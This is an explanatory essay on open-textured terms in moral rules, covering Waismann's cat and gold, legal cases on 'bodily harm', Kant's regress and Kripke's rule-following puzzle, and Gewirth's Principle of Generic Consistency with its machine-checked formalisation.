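# Open-textured terms in rule-based ethics

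## What open texture is and how it differs from vagueness

Everyday morality and much moral philosophy use rules such as "if an act injures someone, it is wrong". The "if" part of such a rule, its antecedent, states when the rule applies, and the rest gives a verdict on the acts that meet it. Open texture is a feature of the words in the antecedent. A word has open texture when a case could arise in which neither its established use nor the facts decide whether it applies. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945 for words like "cat" and "gold". Philosophers of law and ethics later adopted it because it helps to explain how two people can accept the same rule, agree about everything that happened, and still disagree about whether the rule covers it.

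Suppose a teacher finds a pupil's diary and reads it aloud to the class. Ten years later, the pupil still cannot speak in front of strangers, though he has no wound and no doctor has diagnosed an illness. Some competent speakers of English will say that the teacher injured him, because the damage lasted and left him worse off. Others will say that the teacher humiliated him but did not injure him. Both groups may well think the teacher acted wrongly, but they disagree about whether the rule about injury is what makes the act wrong.

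### The form of a rule and the matching step

Let A(x) mean "x injures someone" and W(x) mean "x is wrong", where x is any act, and let c be the teacher's reading of the diary. An argument from the rule to a verdict on c is as follows.

1. For every x, if A(x) then W(x). (the rule)
2. If A(c) then W(c). (from 1, since c is an act)
3. A(c).
4. W(c). (from 2 and 3)

Line 2 follows from line 1, and line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, but line 3 does not follow from any earlier line. Because the rule is a conditional, a person can accept it whether they believe the teacher injured the pupil, believe he did not, or have no view. Denying line 3 does not show that the teacher did nothing wrong. If A(c) is false, the rule implies nothing about c, which may still be wrong under another rule, such as one against cruelty.

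Line 3 comes from matching, which is deciding whether a term in the antecedent is true of the present case. When a teacher breaks a pupil's arm, people match so quickly that they do not notice doing it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that law could not exist without this skill. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he wrote that law works only because people have a "widely diffused capacity" to tell which of its general classes a given act or situation belongs to.

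English judges have had to decide whether "bodily harm", a phrase close in meaning to "injure", covers cases similar to that of the diary. The Offences Against the Person Act 1861 makes it a crime to inflict such harm. In July 1997 the House of Lords held, as The Independent reported, that psychiatric illness can count as bodily harm. In his speech, reproduced in E-lawresources' *R v Ireland*, Lord Steyn conceded that psychiatry was in its infancy in 1861, but held that the drafter's intentions were immaterial and that courts must read the words in the light of current science. In 2006 the Court of Appeal declined to go further. LCCSA's *R v D* (2006), a note from a solicitors' association, reports that the court kept a clear distinction between recognisable psychiatric injury and other states of mind, because blurring it would make the law uncertain. Under that distinction the pupil, who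 has no diagnosis, suffered no bodily harm. The statute's phrase stayed the same throughout, so all of the judges' work was on line 3. Their answer binds English criminal courts, but it leaves open what "injures" covers in the moral rule.

### Waismann's cat, gold and the definition

Waismann had belonged to the Vienna Circle, whose members tied a sentence's meaning to how observation could verify it, and he had published that principle himself in 1930. According to Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture* (2023), Waismann spoke against it on 14 July 1945 in a symposium paper called "Verifiability". His German term was *Porosität der Begriffe* (porosity of concepts), and William Kneale, a fellow speaker, suggested "open texture" as the English translation.

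Waismann asked what it would take to verify that there is a cat next door. One can go and look, stroke the animal and make it purr. But suppose the creature later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Is it a cat with extraordinary properties, or a member of a new species? "Have we rules ready for all imaginable possibilities?" he asked, and he thought the answer was plainly no. Gold seems a harder target, since chemists could define it by the lines in its spectrum. Waismann imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold and also emits a new sort of radiation. Such things do not happen, he granted, but they might, and then chemists would have to modify the definition. (Many philosophers now reply that science fixes what counts as gold, whatever speakers have so far said.)

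Waismann supported his examples with a two-step argument, which Ogleznev (2022) sets out in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*. Nobody can verify an empirical statement conclusively, because the definitions of its terms are incomplete. Those definitions are incomplete because no description of an empirical thing is ever finished. Waismann took his own right hand as an example. He could state its size, shape, colour and tissue, then the chemistry of its bones, and there would always be more to add. A geometer, by contrast, can completely describe a triangle as a triangle by giving its sides and angles.

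Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a predicate P as open-textured if there could be an object *a* such that nothing in the established use of P or in the non-linguistic facts determines whether P holds of *a*. Because the object only has to be possible, "gold" is open-textured today even if the strange radiation never turns up. The definition concerns whether anything determines the answer, not whether anyone knows it. Waismann's talk of never being "absolutely certain" confuses the two, and *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) faults him for it. The criticism is fair, and it matters for moral rules. If the teacher had also broken the pupil's finger and the boy had hidden it, the word "injured" would apply even though bystanders would not know that it did. In an open case, knowing all the facts would not settle whether the word applied.

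Cases that once seemed remote sometimes arise, as in Simon Blackburn's example of "mother", which Shapiro and Roberts quote from his *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*. For most of history, the woman who produced the ovum also carried the foetus and usually reared the child. Blackburn holds that once medicine separates these roles, it is fruitless to ask which woman is the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts explain that the normal use of the word rested on the presupposition that the roles go together, and that this presupposition failed. Speakers can then decide the new cases by agreement, let the word take on two senses, or coin terms such as "gestational mother". But new terms don't by themselves settle how to apply an existing rule. A person who accepts "if someone neglects her mother in old age, she acts wrongly" can learn the new vocabulary and still not know which woman the rule concerns.

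Philosophers disagree about how many concepts have open texture. Waismann held that most empirical concepts have it and mathematical ones do not. Vecht (2020), in *Open texture clarified*, argues that every concept has it except those that mathematicians define algebraically. Imocrante and Zanetti (2020), in *Why Open Texture?*, suspect that Waismann's reasoning is circular if definitions are incomplete only because the words in them are open-textured too. They conclude that he showed only that the concepts people actually use happen to be open-textured, not that concepts must be. Even this weaker result causes trouble for ethics, since moral rules use the words people actually have. "Dead" and "injure" are at least partly empirical words, and nobody defines them algebraically. Moral theorists had already taken up Waismann's idea by 1982, when the dissertation *Open Textured Terms and the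 Place of Discretion in Law and Ethics* examined what they had made of it.

### Why a sharper rule cures vagueness but not open texture

Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary in a term's ordinary use. Waismann's examples were "heap" and "pink". If someone removes grains from a heap one at a time, no single grain seems to make the difference between a heap and something less. People can remedy this by agreeing on a line. Shapiro and Roberts offer one for "tall", on which a man is tall if and only if his height is at least 1.835 metres. The line is arbitrary, but it works because everyone already knew that the doubtful cases lay in the middle of a scale of heights.

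With open texture, nobody knows beforehand where doubt will arise, so nobody knows where to draw the line. Margalit argues in *Open Texture* that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in every possible situation, because people cannot envisage every situation. Making a vague word precise therefore does not remove its open texture. Imocrante and Zanetti borrow an example from the philosopher Fenner Tanswell, in which speakers fix the exact number of hairs below which a person is bald, then meet someone with two heads, one hairless and one not. Their definition is precise about the number of hairs, but it does not cover people with two heads, because the speakers had never considered that case.

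Waismann described open texture as "something like possibility of vagueness", and the 2025 paper on him and Wittgenstein rejects this too. The objection has some force. A cat that returns from the dead does not sit on a scale between clear cats and clear non-cats, as a man of middling height sits between the tall and the short, so doubt about whether it is a cat need not concern a blurred boundary. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on whether one phenomenon is a kind of the other, since some philosophers call any indeterminacy of meaning "vague". Imocrante and Zanetti also point out that Shapiro has elsewhere used "open texture" for cases well inside a word's normal range where competent speakers may go either way, such as the middle cards in a row of 2,000 that shades from green to yellow. Ordinary vagueness is full of open texture in that sense, but not in Waismann's.

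An open-textured word can still be useful. Shapiro and Roberts distinguish clarity from precision. A word is precise if its extension, the set of things it is true of, is determinate in every possible situation. It is clear if it is defined well enough for the situations in which people use it. "Injure" is clear enough for broken arms and burns, and a rule containing it can guide most of what people do to one another. But it is not precise, and people discover this only when they meet a case like the diary.

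### Five troubles with one rule

Open texture is easy to confuse with other ways a rule can fail to settle a case. The injury rule can fail in all of these ways.

**Ambiguity.** "Injure" has an older sense, close to the Latin *iniuria*, in which to injure someone is to violate his rights. If the boy had a right to keep his diary private, the teacher injured him in this sense on the first morning, whatever happened in the next ten years. This reading also makes the rule nearly empty, since it then forbids only wronging people. This kind of ambiguity disappears once the speaker explains which sense she meant.

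The word "injure" is vague because a pinprick hardly injures anyone and a fractured skull certainly does, but scratches, bruises and sprains fall in between. People could settle cases like bruises by stipulating that an act injures only if the damage takes more than a day to heal. That rule would not settle the diary case, where people know the effect has lasted ten years but doubt whether it is the right kind of damage.

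The diary is a plausible but contestable example of open texture. Humiliation is familiar, and a critic could say that English usage already settles whether the pupil was injured: he was if "injured pride" is literal, and he was not if it is a figure of speech. A less familiar case avoids this objection. A man whose memory has failed keeps everything he needs to know on his phone, including his address and his children's names, and someone wipes it. He has lost what another man might lose through a blow to the head, but nobody has touched him. It is unclear whether this is injury or damage to property, because when people talk about injury they ordinarily assume that a person's memory is inside his body, much as they assumed when talking about mothers that one woman filled all the roles.

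**Exceptions.** Suppose a woman breaks an attacker's wrist to get free. She plainly injured him, so A(c) is true, but most people deny that she did wrong. They accept that the term applies but reject the conditional in this case. They therefore treat the rule as defeasible, meaning that it holds unless someone shows an exception. In *On the Open Texture of Law*, Schauer (2011) distinguishes defeasibility from the open texture of language, against Hart, who had applied Waismann's phrase to law itself. Schauer argues that defeasibility is a contingent feature of certain rules in certain legal systems, not part of what it is to be a rule. If so, people could adopt an injury rule with no exceptions and would still have to decide whether it applies to the phone case.

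Rules can conflict even when their terms clearly apply. Suppose a passer-by accepts the rules "if an act injures someone, it is wrong" and "if an act abandons someone to die, it is wrong". He can pull a child from a burning car only by dislocating her shoulder. Pulling her out clearly injures her and walking away clearly abandons her to die, so every option is wrong under his rules. He needs a way to rank the rules, or an exception to one of them, because a better understanding of "injure" would not help him.

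People often argue about one of these under the name of another. Someone who thinks the teacher had good reason to read the diary may say that the boy "wasn't really hurt" when he actually wants an exception to the rule. One way to check is to imagine that the teacher had no good reason but the effects on the boy were the same. If the speaker now says that the boy was hurt, his earlier denial was probably about the justification.

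### Two kinds of experience

Matching may draw on two kinds of experience, which correspond to the two halves of Shapiro and Roberts's definition. One is observation of the present facts: what the teacher read out, how the boy reacted, and what he can and cannot do ten years later. The other is familiarity with how people have applied the term before. Imocrante and Zanetti make a similar division. In their account, a thing is definitely an F only if speakers' thoughts and practices determine the conditions for being F, and the facts about the thing determine that it meets them.

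A person can have either kind of experience without the other. A foreign visitor who sat in the classroom all week might know exactly what happened but not whether English speakers call that sort of thing an injury. A lexicographer who had collected a thousand uses of "injure" could not help until somebody told her about the diary. The judges in 1997 needed both medical knowledge of psychiatric illness and an understanding of how "bodily harm" is used in its statutory context.

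This also gives a rough way to tell open texture from ignorance. If a doctor's report or a few more examples of usage would answer the question, someone lacked experience and the case was never open. The philosopher J. L. Austin, whom Ogleznev compares with Waismann, imagined a bird that everyone has properly identified as a goldfinch and that then explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. The onlookers have seen everything that happened and know the word "goldfinch" as well as anyone. Austin did not think they had been wrong to call it a goldfinch, but he said of the case that "we don't know what to say".

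## Why a rule cannot be completed by rules for applying it

When people disagree about whether the teacher injured the pupil, it often helps to write down what counts as an injury so that everyone can check the diary case against the text. But three arguments are meant to show that adding more rules can never fully settle how to apply a rule: one by Immanuel Kant about judgment, one about definitions, and one by Ludwig Wittgenstein that Saul Kripke later turned into a sceptical puzzle. People often take these arguments to prove more than they do. For example, none of them shows that the diary case has no answer.

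### Kant's regress

Kant gave his argument in *The Analytic of Principles*, a part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He defined judgment as the power to tell whether something falls under a given rule. He thought logic could not supply general instructions for judgment, because the instructions would be further rules, and applying them would take judgment again.

1. To apply "if an act injures someone, it is wrong" to the diary case, a person must decide whether the teacher injured the pupil.
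2. Suppose that every such decision requires a rule for making it.
3. Then the person needs another rule, such as "an act injures someone if it does lasting damage to what he can do".
4. This rule has an antecedent too. The person must decide whether being unable to speak in front of strangers is damage of that kind, which by 2 requires yet another rule, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can work through an endless series of rules before deciding, yet people do decide whether rules apply.
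6. So 2 is false, and people make some of these decisions without a rule for making them.

The argument is valid and its premises are hard to deny. Kant had reached the same conclusion before the *Critique*. Dunn (2020), in *What is orientation in judgment?*, cites an earlier note of his saying, in effect, that there can be no rules for applying rules.

Kant also held that judgment "can be practised only, and cannot be taught". He wrote that a physician, a judge or a ruler may know many excellent rules, and even teach them, yet stumble when applying them. Such a person may lack a natural power of judgment, or may not have had enough training through examples and practice. In a footnote, Kant called the lack of judgment stupidity and said it had no remedy.

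The regress supports only the claim that a teacher cannot pass on judgment entirely in the form of rules. It doesn't show that some people are born without judgment, or that schooling cannot improve it. A medical student learns something by looking at two hundred rashes with a dermatologist, even if neither could write it down.

Kant granted that examples sharpen judgment, and he called them its "go-cart", meaning the wheeled frame that once held toddlers upright. But he thought they usually do some harm to a person's understanding of the rule, because few examples fit a rule exactly and people who rely on them get used to treating the rule as a formula instead of grasping it in general. A judge who had only seen injuries caused by blows might come to think that an injury requires a blow.

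The regress applies only to rules that a person consults. Some rule might still describe what she does when she consults nothing, as a grammarian's rules describe the speech of people who have never read them. Kant believed in rules of this sort. He held that the concept "dog" signifies a rule by which the imagination can outline a four-footed animal, and he called the process "an art concealed in the depths of the human soul". The regress therefore does not prove that nobody could codify good judgment.

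Kant also limited his claim to general logic, which leaves out the content of rules. He thought philosophy could specify in advance which cases a few pure concepts, such as cause, apply to. In *The Regress Argument in Kant, Wittgenstein, and the Pittsburgh "Pragmatists"*, Margolis argues that this is why Kant was never troubled by the regress, and that the regress becomes a serious problem again for anyone who rejects that part of his system. The exception makes little difference for moral rules, because people learn concepts such as injury from experience.

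### The chain of definitions

Definitions do no better than instructions, because each definition uses new words that need definitions of their own. Suppose "injure" means "harm", "harm" means "set back someone's interests", and an interest is anything in which a person has a stake. "Stake" then needs a definition too. Any such chain of definitions must go on forever, return to a word already used, or stop.

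A chain of definitions cannot go on forever without repeating a word, because people have a finite vocabulary. Once a word repeats, the definitions are circular. Someone who knows neither "harm" nor "injury" cannot learn them from a dictionary that defines each as the other. So a chain that explains anything to a beginner must end at an undefined word, called an operational predicate, which people must apply directly to the facts.

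Definitions can still settle some cases. Under the definition above, the teacher injured the pupil because the teacher's act set back the pupil's interest in being able to speak in front of strangers. But this definition is very broad. A man who burns down a merchant's uninsured warehouse also sets back the merchant's interests, and so injures him, even if the merchant is abroad at the time. To avoid that result, one could count only a person's interests in their own body and mind. But to apply this narrower definition to the man with the failing memory whose phone somebody wiped, one has to know whether what he kept on the phone was part of his mind, so the doubt about "injure" becomes a doubt about "mind".

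The chain argument proves that no finite set of definitions can define all of its own words without going in a circle. It doesn't prove that the undefined words are unclear, or which words they have to be, so it doesn't imply that doubt will always come back like this. Most people could not define "red", but they can easily tell that blood and ripe tomatoes are red. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein gave the sound of a clarinet as an example of something a person can know but be unable to say.

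Wittgenstein also held that an explanation is not defective just because its own words could be explained further. Suppose someone explains that by "Moses" he means the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt. A listener can ask what he means by "Egypt" and "Israelites", and could keep asking, even about words like "red" and "sweet". Wittgenstein replied that an explanation needs a further one only when there is a misunderstanding to prevent. An explanation has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every one that somebody can imagine.

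Axioms can constrain a word that lacks a definition, but they do not settle which things it applies to. Fontanella (2019) describes how Henri Poincaré and David Hilbert came to see the axioms of geometry as definitions in disguise, which fix the meaning of basic terms like "point" and "line". Suppose a moralist tries to do the same for "injure" by laying down that whoever injures someone wrongs him, that whoever injures someone owes him amends, and that nobody injures a person who agreed to what was done. These axioms constrain the word, but all three remain plausible if "robs" replaces "injures" throughout, so they do not determine which acts are injuries. Hilbert accepted the same consequence for geometry. In an 1899 letter to the logician Gottlob Frege, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy*, he wrote that his theorems would hold even of "love,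 law, chimney-sweep", provided those things stood in the relations that the axioms require. That freedom is useful to a geometer, but someone applying a moral rule to a case still has to decide which acts the word covers.

### Wittgenstein's pupil and Kripke's sceptic

Wittgenstein raised a further difficulty, which arises even when every word is familiar. He asked where it is laid down that a walker should follow a signpost in the direction of its finger and not the opposite way. He also described a builder's assistant who looks up written signs in a table, reading straight across from each sign to a picture of a stone. Someone could add arrows to show that the table should be read this way, and then a rule for reading the arrows. Wittgenstein asked whether the table had been incomplete without these additions, which an assistant who already read it correctly would not have missed.

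Wittgenstein's best-known example is a pupil learning to write number series. The teacher has tested him on numbers up to 1000 and now asks him to continue the series "+2" beyond that. He writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, since he handled all of them correctly. He naturally understands "+2" as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000".

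From cases like this Wittgenstein derived a paradox, which one can set out in four steps.

1. The examples that a learner has seen fit more than one way of going on.
2. Only an interpretation of the rule could pick out one of these ways as correct.
3. An interpretation is itself a form of words or signs, and people can take it in more than one way.
4. So nothing picks out a correct way. Any action accords with the rule on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another.

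Kripke, an American philosopher, developed the paradox in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* notes that he offered it only as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and doubted that Wittgenstein would have approved of all his formulations. Imagine a woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", whose symbol is ⊕:

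x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Her past answers fit this suggestion. For instance, 20 ⊕ 30 and 20 + 30 are both 50. But 68 is not less than 57, so 68 ⊕ 57 = 5. If she meant quus all along and wants to use the word as she did before, she should answer 5.

The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, whatever anybody means by "plus". He grants that the woman's memory is perfect and that she calculates without error. He wants to know which fact about her makes it true that she meant addition by "plus". She might say that she had learned a general procedure, which was to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. But she had only ever counted heaps of limited size, so the sceptic can ask the same question about what she meant by "count".

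She might say instead that she was disposed to answer 125 even before anyone asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives Kripke's response. Some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition to add them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and a mistake in carrying a digit does not change what they mean.

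After rejecting several other candidates, Kripke's sceptic concludes that no such fact exists and that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke called this "insane and intolerable". The solution he attributed to Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact about the individual. People may say that the woman means addition if, in enough cases, her answers agree with those of her community.

Wittgenstein rejected step 2. He wrote that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that it shows in what people call obeying a rule or going against it in actual cases. He wanted to restrict the word "interpretation" to replacing one expression of a rule with another. A walker who has learned to use signposts turns the way the finger points without first putting the rule into other words. He counts as following the sign because there is a custom of using signposts. If someone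 keeps asking him to justify the turn, he will run out of reasons and say that this is simply what he does.

This reply succeeds against the paradox as stated. Step 2 assumes that a person must put a rule into other words before it can guide her, and Kant's regress had already shown that this cannot be so every time. Whether it also answers Kripke is less clear, since one can still ask what makes the walker's trained response correct and not just usual. According to Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, most of the book's first readers thought that Kripke had neglected Wittgenstein's reply. Many philosophers nevertheless came to see the sceptic's problem as a real one, whoever it belonged to, and Verheggen judges that the issues are still unresolved. (John McDowell has used the reply in his account of moral concepts.)

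### Why "plus" and "injure" are different

A finite rule can settle infinitely many cases, so the infinity of possible cases does not show that a rule must leave some of them open. For example, a whole number in decimal notation is even if and only if its last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. This rule lists only five digits, but it settles whether any whole number is even, including 7,318,406, which perhaps nobody has thought about before.

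The rule works because every numeral, however long, has exactly one last digit, and there are only ten digits it could be. Whoever wrote the rule knew in advance every difference between numbers that could matter to it. Nobody has a comparable list for acts and the ways they affect people. Waismann's argument depends on this lack of foresight, not on the number of cases.

Kant's regress applies to even numbers as much as to injuries. To use the rule about last digits, a child must recognise a 6. Her teacher could describe a 6 as a closed loop with a tail at the top, but then she would have to recognise loops and tails. At some point she just sees that it is a 6, without applying a rule. Yet 7,318,406 is still definitely even. So an answer can be determinate even when people rely partly on recognition without a rule to reach it.

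Kripke's puzzle does not explain what is special about open-textured words either, because it applies equally to every word. Verheggen repeats his example of "tabair", which applies to any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair that is. Similarly, we can define "quinjure" so that an act quinjures someone if it amuses him at the base of the tower or injures him anywhere else. Suppose a teacher breaks a pupil's arm at the base of the tower, where nobody has ever used the word "injure". The sceptic can ask what shows that people did not mean "quinjure" by "injure" all along, even though no one would call a broken arm a borderline injury.

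If the sceptic is right, nothing determines that "injure" applies to this broken arm or that "68 + 57" stands for 125, so the case of the wiped phone is no less settled than those two. If he is wrong, something does fix how "plus" applies to new numbers, but that leaves open whether something similar fixes how "injure" applies to the phone. Either way, his argument does not explain why people hesitate about the phone but not about the sum or the arm.

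Some answers to the sceptic may explain why "injure" is open-textured in a way that "plus" is not. Verheggen summarises one by James Shaw, who argues that a person meant addition by "plus" because addition is the most regular continuation of the core of good answers that the person and others have given. Quus would be a strange break in the pattern. If Shaw is right, the phone case may be unsettled because people could call wiping it an injury or damage to property, and either choice would continue past usage about as smoothly. Shaw's answer is only one of many and remains in dispute, but it at least treats the two words differently, as any explanation of open texture must.

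Wittgenstein had a separate example of a case that the rules for a word don't cover. Someone sees a chair and goes to fetch it, but it disappears. A few moments later it is back and he can touch it, and then it disappears again, or seems to. "Have you rules ready for such cases", Wittgenstein asked, in almost the same words as Waismann. The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 has made a mistake that any adult can correct, but a person who goes on calling the vanishing object a chair has not made a mistake, and neither has someone who refuses to. Wittgenstein didn't think that the lack of a rule here stops people from attaching a meaning to "chair", or that they feel its absence when they use the word.

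### Matching without a rule and matching without an answer

Matching a term to a case is unguided if the person has no rule to consult about whether the term applies. It is undetermined if nothing fixes whether the term applies, as in the open cases Waismann imagined. Kant's regress proves only that some matching is unguided.

People can be right or wrong in applying a word without consulting a rule, as when a listener recognises the sound of a clarinet. A rule can also fail to determine an answer. Wittgenstein compared the formulas y = x² and y ≠ x². If x is 3, the first gives 9, while the second rules out 9 and leaves every other number. A student can follow the second formula exactly and still not have a determinate value for y. Speakers who define baldness by a number of hairs are in a similar position when they meet a man with two heads, because their definition does not settle whether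 he is bald.

The contrast between these formulas also remains despite the puzzle about the pupil, which raises general doubts about how anyone follows any rule. Within the shared practice of algebra, people who have learned it all get 9 from y = x² when x is 3, and they all agree that y ≠ x² has no single solution.

Deciding what counts as an injury takes judgment, but it does not follow that the answer is up to whoever is judging. People often make this mistake in arguments about moral rules. A magistrate who decides that a fractured skull is no injury is wrong, even if nobody ever gave him a rule for recognising injuries. Kant's remark that a learned judge can stumble makes sense only if there is a right way to apply the rule.

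But practice will not supply an answer where none exists. A talented, well-trained judge might still hesitate over the wiped phone. He may need a different ability, which Kant described in 1790. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, Kant distinguished "determining" judgment, which brings a case under a concept one already has, from "reflecting" judgment, which looks for a concept to fit the case. The regress concerns only determining judgment. Coining "gestational mother" was closer to reflecting judgment.

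It can be hard for a person to tell whether the answer is determined, because she may run out of reasons either way. Other people's responses are some evidence. If people with the same training and facts all agree, as they do about 68 + 57 and a broken arm, the answer is probably determined, although a whole community can share a mistake. If they disagree about the wiped phone, and neither side can point to anything the other has missed, the answer is probably not determined.

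## Axioms, definitions and more specific rules

People can accept the regress arguments and still think that better rules would settle most cases. Wittgenstein himself held that an explanation only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, so a moralist doesn't need a rule for every imaginable case. She needs a few principles that everyone must accept and definitions that connect those principles to words people apply in the same way, and she must be willing to add a clause when a new case causes trouble. Here, an axiomatist is someone who thinks this can be done, and a critic is someone who thinks doubts about how to apply the rules will keep coming back.

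### Locke's theorem and Hume's reply

The English philosopher John Locke thought that people could prove moral truths as geometers prove theorems. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) he claimed that "where there is no property there is no injustice" is as certain as anything in Euclid. He defined property as a right to something and injustice as the violation of such a right, so if nobody has a right to anything, nobody can commit an injustice.

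Locke thought morality could be demonstrated like geometry because people put together ideas like injustice themselves, as geometers do with triangles, and so can know exactly what is in them. People find gold in the world, by contrast, and may always learn something new about it. He admitted that moral ideas are more complicated than shapes and that people use moral words loosely, and he recommended definitions as the remedy. If he was right, Waismann's argument fails for moral words, because it depends on nobody ever finishing the description of an empirical thing. However, the acts that people call unjust are events in the world, even if people made up the idea of injustice, and new kinds of act keep appearing. Locke's friend William Molyneux urged him to write out the whole demonstration, but he never did.

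The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Enquiries Concerning the Human Understanding and Concerning the Principles of Morals*, replied that Locke's theorem is unlike those of geometry. Someone who knows exactly what squares and right-angled triangles are still has to work through a proof to learn that the square on the longest side equals the squares on the other two sides combined. Locke's theorem needs no such proof, because it only repeats part of his definition of injustice as a violation of property.

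Hume also thought that Locke's kind of definition, which explains injustice in terms of property, was circular. In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, he objected to the common definition of justice as a constant will to give everyone his due, because it presupposes that right and property exist before justice does. In his view, people created property by settling on rules of justice.

Hume was right about this theorem. Suppose an employer pays a woman less than the men who do the same job. By Locke's definitions, this is unjust if she has a right to equal pay, but anyone unsure whether it is unjust will be just as unsure whether she has that right. Other moral proofs may tell us more. A definition of "triangle" is no more informative than Locke's definition of "injustice", yet geometers get surprising theorems by combining several definitions with axioms. The axiomatist therefore needs a longer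 proof that uses axioms as well as definitions.

### Gewirth's principle

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth offered one in *Reason and Morality* (1978). His conclusion was the Principle of Generic Consistency, on which everyone ought to respect the generic rights of the people her actions affect, as well as her own. Generic rights are rights to freedom and well-being, which a person needs whatever she is trying to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument from the point of view of anybody who acts. In outline:

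1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to achieve it.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as goods I cannot do without.
4. So I must hold that other people ought not to interfere with them, which is to claim a right to them.
5. My only ground for this claim is that I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must accept that every agent has the same right.

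"Good" in line 1 means only that the agent sees her purpose as worth achieving. A burglar regards breaking into houses as good in this sense. Gewirth argued that an agent who denies these rights contradicts something she already accepts by acting at all. He didn't try to derive the rights directly from facts about what agents need.

If the argument works, it can settle cases that the injury rule left in doubt. Well-being in Gewirth's sense includes life, health and mental equilibrium, but also whatever keeps a person's ability to act from shrinking, such as safety from theft and broken promises. The man with the failing memory can no longer find his way home after somebody wipes his phone, so he has lost some of his well-being, whether or not the loss counts as an injury or as damage to his property. The pupil who cannot speak in front of strangers can also do less than he could before. This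 is the best kind of result an axiomatist can hope for, because she has derived a verdict that doesn't depend on the word "injure", even though the word is no clearer than before.

Most philosophers have not accepted the argument. Even Beyleveld, one of its main defenders, concedes in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) that it met with widespread scepticism. The most disputed step is line 4. A tennis player who wants to win needs her opponent to miss the ball sooner or later, but she doesn't think that he ought to miss it. A critic can likewise say that I need freedom and well-being, and will fight anyone who tries to take them, but that it doesn't follow that I must think other people have a duty to leave them alone. Gewirth answers that nobody can do without freedom and well-being, whereas a tennis player can do without winning. This makes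 the need greater, but it is not obvious why a greater need should create a duty for someone else.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, put the argument into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. This is a program in which people write a proof in a formal language, and which then checks every inference. An ordinary laptop verifies their whole proof in under a second. Two definitions matter most here, where *a* is any individual and FWB stands for having freedom and well-being:

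Agent(a) if and only if there is some purpose E such that ActsOnPurpose(a, E)

RightTo(a, FWB) if and only if it is obligatory that nobody interferes with a's having FWB

The theorem is that for every x, if Agent(x) then RightTo(x, FWB).

To complete the proof, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated. One is that if something is possible and is by definition good for an agent, it ought to come about. Another is that if something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. The proof needs the first premise to get past line 4, so anyone who denied that a need creates a duty will now deny that premise. Using a computer didn't end the dispute, but it turned a vague suspicion about a step into a specific premise that people can accept or reject.

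They also added an axiom that some individual interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not possible in the circumstances. The proof uses this axiom to replace one statement with the other. But if an avalanche buries a climber and makes his well-being impossible, the axiom implies that some individual has interfered with it. Few people would use "interfere" like that. A program that checks inferences cannot detect this departure from ordinary usage, since it would accept the same proof with any other word in place of "interfere", just as Hilbert's theorems would hold of any chimney-sweeps that satisfied his axioms.

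### Who counts as an agent

The checked proof does not settle to whom the principle applies. It defines "Agent" but not "ActsOnPurpose", which a few axioms link to other terms. According to one axiom, for example, whatever an agent acts for is good in his eyes. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026) include some sample inferences about two speakers, X and Y, in the complete proof text of *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*. They derive that Y must accept X's right to freedom and well-being, but they enter it as an axiom that X and Y regard themselves as agents. To show that their assumptions don't contradict one another, they had another program search for a situation in which all of them are true, and it found one that contains a single individual. This result doesn't show whether a two-year-old or a dolphin is an agent.

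Defenders of Gewirth have tried to fill this gap. Beyleveld and Pattinson, in *Defending Moral Precaution as a Solution to the Problem of Other Minds*, accept that nobody can know for certain that anyone else is an agent. They argue that mistaking a thing for an agent does not lead me to violate Gewirth's principle, but treating an agent as a mere thing does violate it. They conclude that I must treat whatever behaves like an agent as one.

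This replaces a hidden fact with something people can observe, which is progress. Beyleveld and Pattinson then distinguish four levels of behaviour. Normal adults are at the top because they clearly behave like agents. Beings about which Beyleveld and Pattinson are unsure, such as dolphins, some birds and children who are just learning to communicate, are at the second level. Beings that show some of the required abilities, such as dogs, earthworms and computers that partly regulate themselves, are at the third. Rocks are at the bottom because they clearly don't behave like agents. Beyleveld and Pattinson add that this ranking is their personal judgment, and they leave out embryos and patients in a persistent vegetative state because they don't know where to put them. Beings below the top level get some protection, depending on how closely they resemble agents, and Beyleveld and Pattinson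 admit that their ways of measuring this are "vague and rather analogical". Søren Holm and John Coggon, the critics to whom they were replying, thought that real caution would put many animals at the top level, and the two sides could disagree about this even if they both accepted every line of Gewirth's proof.

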